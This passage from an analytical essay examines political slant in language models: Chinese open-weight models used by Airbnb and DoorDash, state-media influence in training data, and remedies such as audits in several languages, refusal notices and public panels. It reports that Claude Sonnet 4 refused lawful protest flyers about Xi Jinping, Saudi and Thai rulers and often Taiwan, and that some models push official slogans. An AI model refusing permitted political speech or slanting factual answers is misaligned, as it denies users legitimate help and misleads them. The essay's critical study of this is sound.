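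They believe the influence has so far been indirect and probably unintended, and Osmonbekov also stresses that there is no evidence Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Other governments now have a reason to try such manipulation. State outlets are often free while independent newspapers charge readers, so web crawlers can collect the official version more easily.

### The makers' own views

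Political slant has sources besides training data. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. This method avoids direct questions about a model's opinions, which tend to get inconsistent answers.

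American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. Baidu's model was more favourable to China and Russia than Alibaba's was, perhaps because Baidu sells mainly to Chinese customers.

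The study doesn't show that anyone chose these views deliberately. It also depends on models to interpret their own writing, and its list of people contains too many Westerners. But the differences within countries suggest that a government isn't the only thing that shapes a model's politics.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that neutrality is an ideological idea and that laws enforcing it are open to political abuse. They prefer laws that make developers disclose their choices and that prevent a few models from dominating. Their objection to enforced neutrality is a serious problem for the American order against "woke AI", which requires government suppliers to provide neutral models.

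Their argument has limits, because a rule can require accuracy about settled facts, or equal help for both sides of a dispute, without defining a neutral ideology. A model that describes Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese weapons scientist is wrong whatever the reader's politics, even if there is no neutral tone in which to describe Edward Snowden.

### Chinese models inside American products

Companies can download many Chinese models and run them on their own computers, so a Chinese developer's choices can affect people who have never heard of the developer. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies already use these models widely, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance,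 coding and taking inventory among the uses.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company pays the developers, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

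Running a model on local servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will go to China, but it doesn't remove restrictions that the developer trained into the model. For most customers this hardly matters, because questions about refunds, for example, don't involve subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The restrictions may matter more in travel. In the CEIAS test, Qwen 3.5 gave heavily politicised answers to 97.5% of questions about Taiwan. Its answer to one about the national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Airbnb's customised versions may behave quite differently, and Qwen used official slogans in answers about other places less often than Kimi or DeepSeek did.

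The committees have their own political interest and want the United States to develop competing models that companies can download. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The cost warning is plausible, because companies chose these models partly for their price. An American replacement would change whose values customers receive, but customers would be no better informed unless somebody told them which model they were using.

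### American models and foreign rulers

American models can also extend the reach of foreign restrictions. In its July 2026 study, the Oversight Board asked models for protest flyers about political leaders. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests about Xi Jinping, and all five about the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. It wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. The Board imagines demonstrators in Brisbane protesting events in China or Saudi Arabia. Australian law allows their flyers, but some chatbots might not help write them.

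This restraint isn't technically necessary. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for critical flyers and poems, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for free countries as for repressive ones. Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of such requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the study's four other free countries. The model may have associated Taiwan with tension over China.

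The Board suspects that weaker patterns come from training data and consistent ones from later alignment work. To users, the result resembles a hidden limit even if no government asked for it. It does not meet the condition that a restriction should apply only where the law does.

### Remedies

The Oversight Board's proposed notices about refusals would help with open limits. The notices should draw on the company's records, not on the model's own explanation. This is easy when a separate filter blocks a request but much harder when the refusal results from training, since the company may not know which law, document or instruction produced it. A business that runs a downloaded copy knows even less, so the Board also asks developers to give business customers standard documentation about these limits.

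AI companies could also publish government demands that affect training or output. Google, Meta and X already release some information about government requests to remove content. This would expose direct orders, but not the influence of state media in the training data, because that influence doesn't involve a demand.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has proposed a policy against a different kind of concealment because it is concerned that AI companies secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls that premise speculative and regards the refusals measured by the Oversight Board as the real problem. A rule against concealment is sensible, but officials may be slow to punish a distortion their own government wanted.

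Choice among models protects users from a single company's slant, provided that the models differ and users know how they differ. The Brisbane demonstrators, for example, could try Grok. But Airbnb's guests don't choose the model that answers them, and DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Choice also does little about a bias that competing models share. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when answering in Chinese. A government can also block foreign models, as China does.

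Audits are the best way to find hidden limits and official slogans, but they need to cover several languages. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS test, Chinese positions dominated 8% of the Chinese model GLM-5's answers in English and 62% in Mandarin. An auditor who tested only in English would have thought the model fairly safe. Auditors must also look for the kind of deflection that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese. Such audits are affordable, as the whole CEIAS test needed only 11,840 answers (1,480 questions, four models and two languages). An AI judge scored those answers, so people should still check a sample of its scores.

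These remedies leave open what the limits should be. Developers or legislators could ask the public, but the form of the question matters. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) suggests that general comments may not be enough. It defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A researcher could ask people about a time they decided whether to sign a petition, and what mattered to them, instead of asking whether chatbots should help with petitions.

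Even good answers may not add up to a decision. Suppose a panel has three equal groups and must choose how a model responds to requests about protests abroad:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Help | Help with a legal warning | Refuse |
| B | Help with a legal warning | Refuse | Help |
| C | Refuse | Help | Help with a legal warning |

Groups A and C prefer plain help over help with a warning, A and B prefer the warning over a refusal, and B and C prefer a refusal over plain help. Whatever the panel chooses, two thirds of its members prefer one of the other options, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. If a ministry or a company runs the panel, public input may make the organizer's own preference look democratic.

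A majority can also vote to silence a minority, so some questions shouldn't go to a vote. Gabriel sees human rights as a promising source of such limits, because people from many traditions support them for different reasons. A panel could then decide how often a model warns users about legal risks, but not whether it may criticise a king. But human rights mainly concern what states owe individuals, so somebody still has to work out how they apply to a chatbot.
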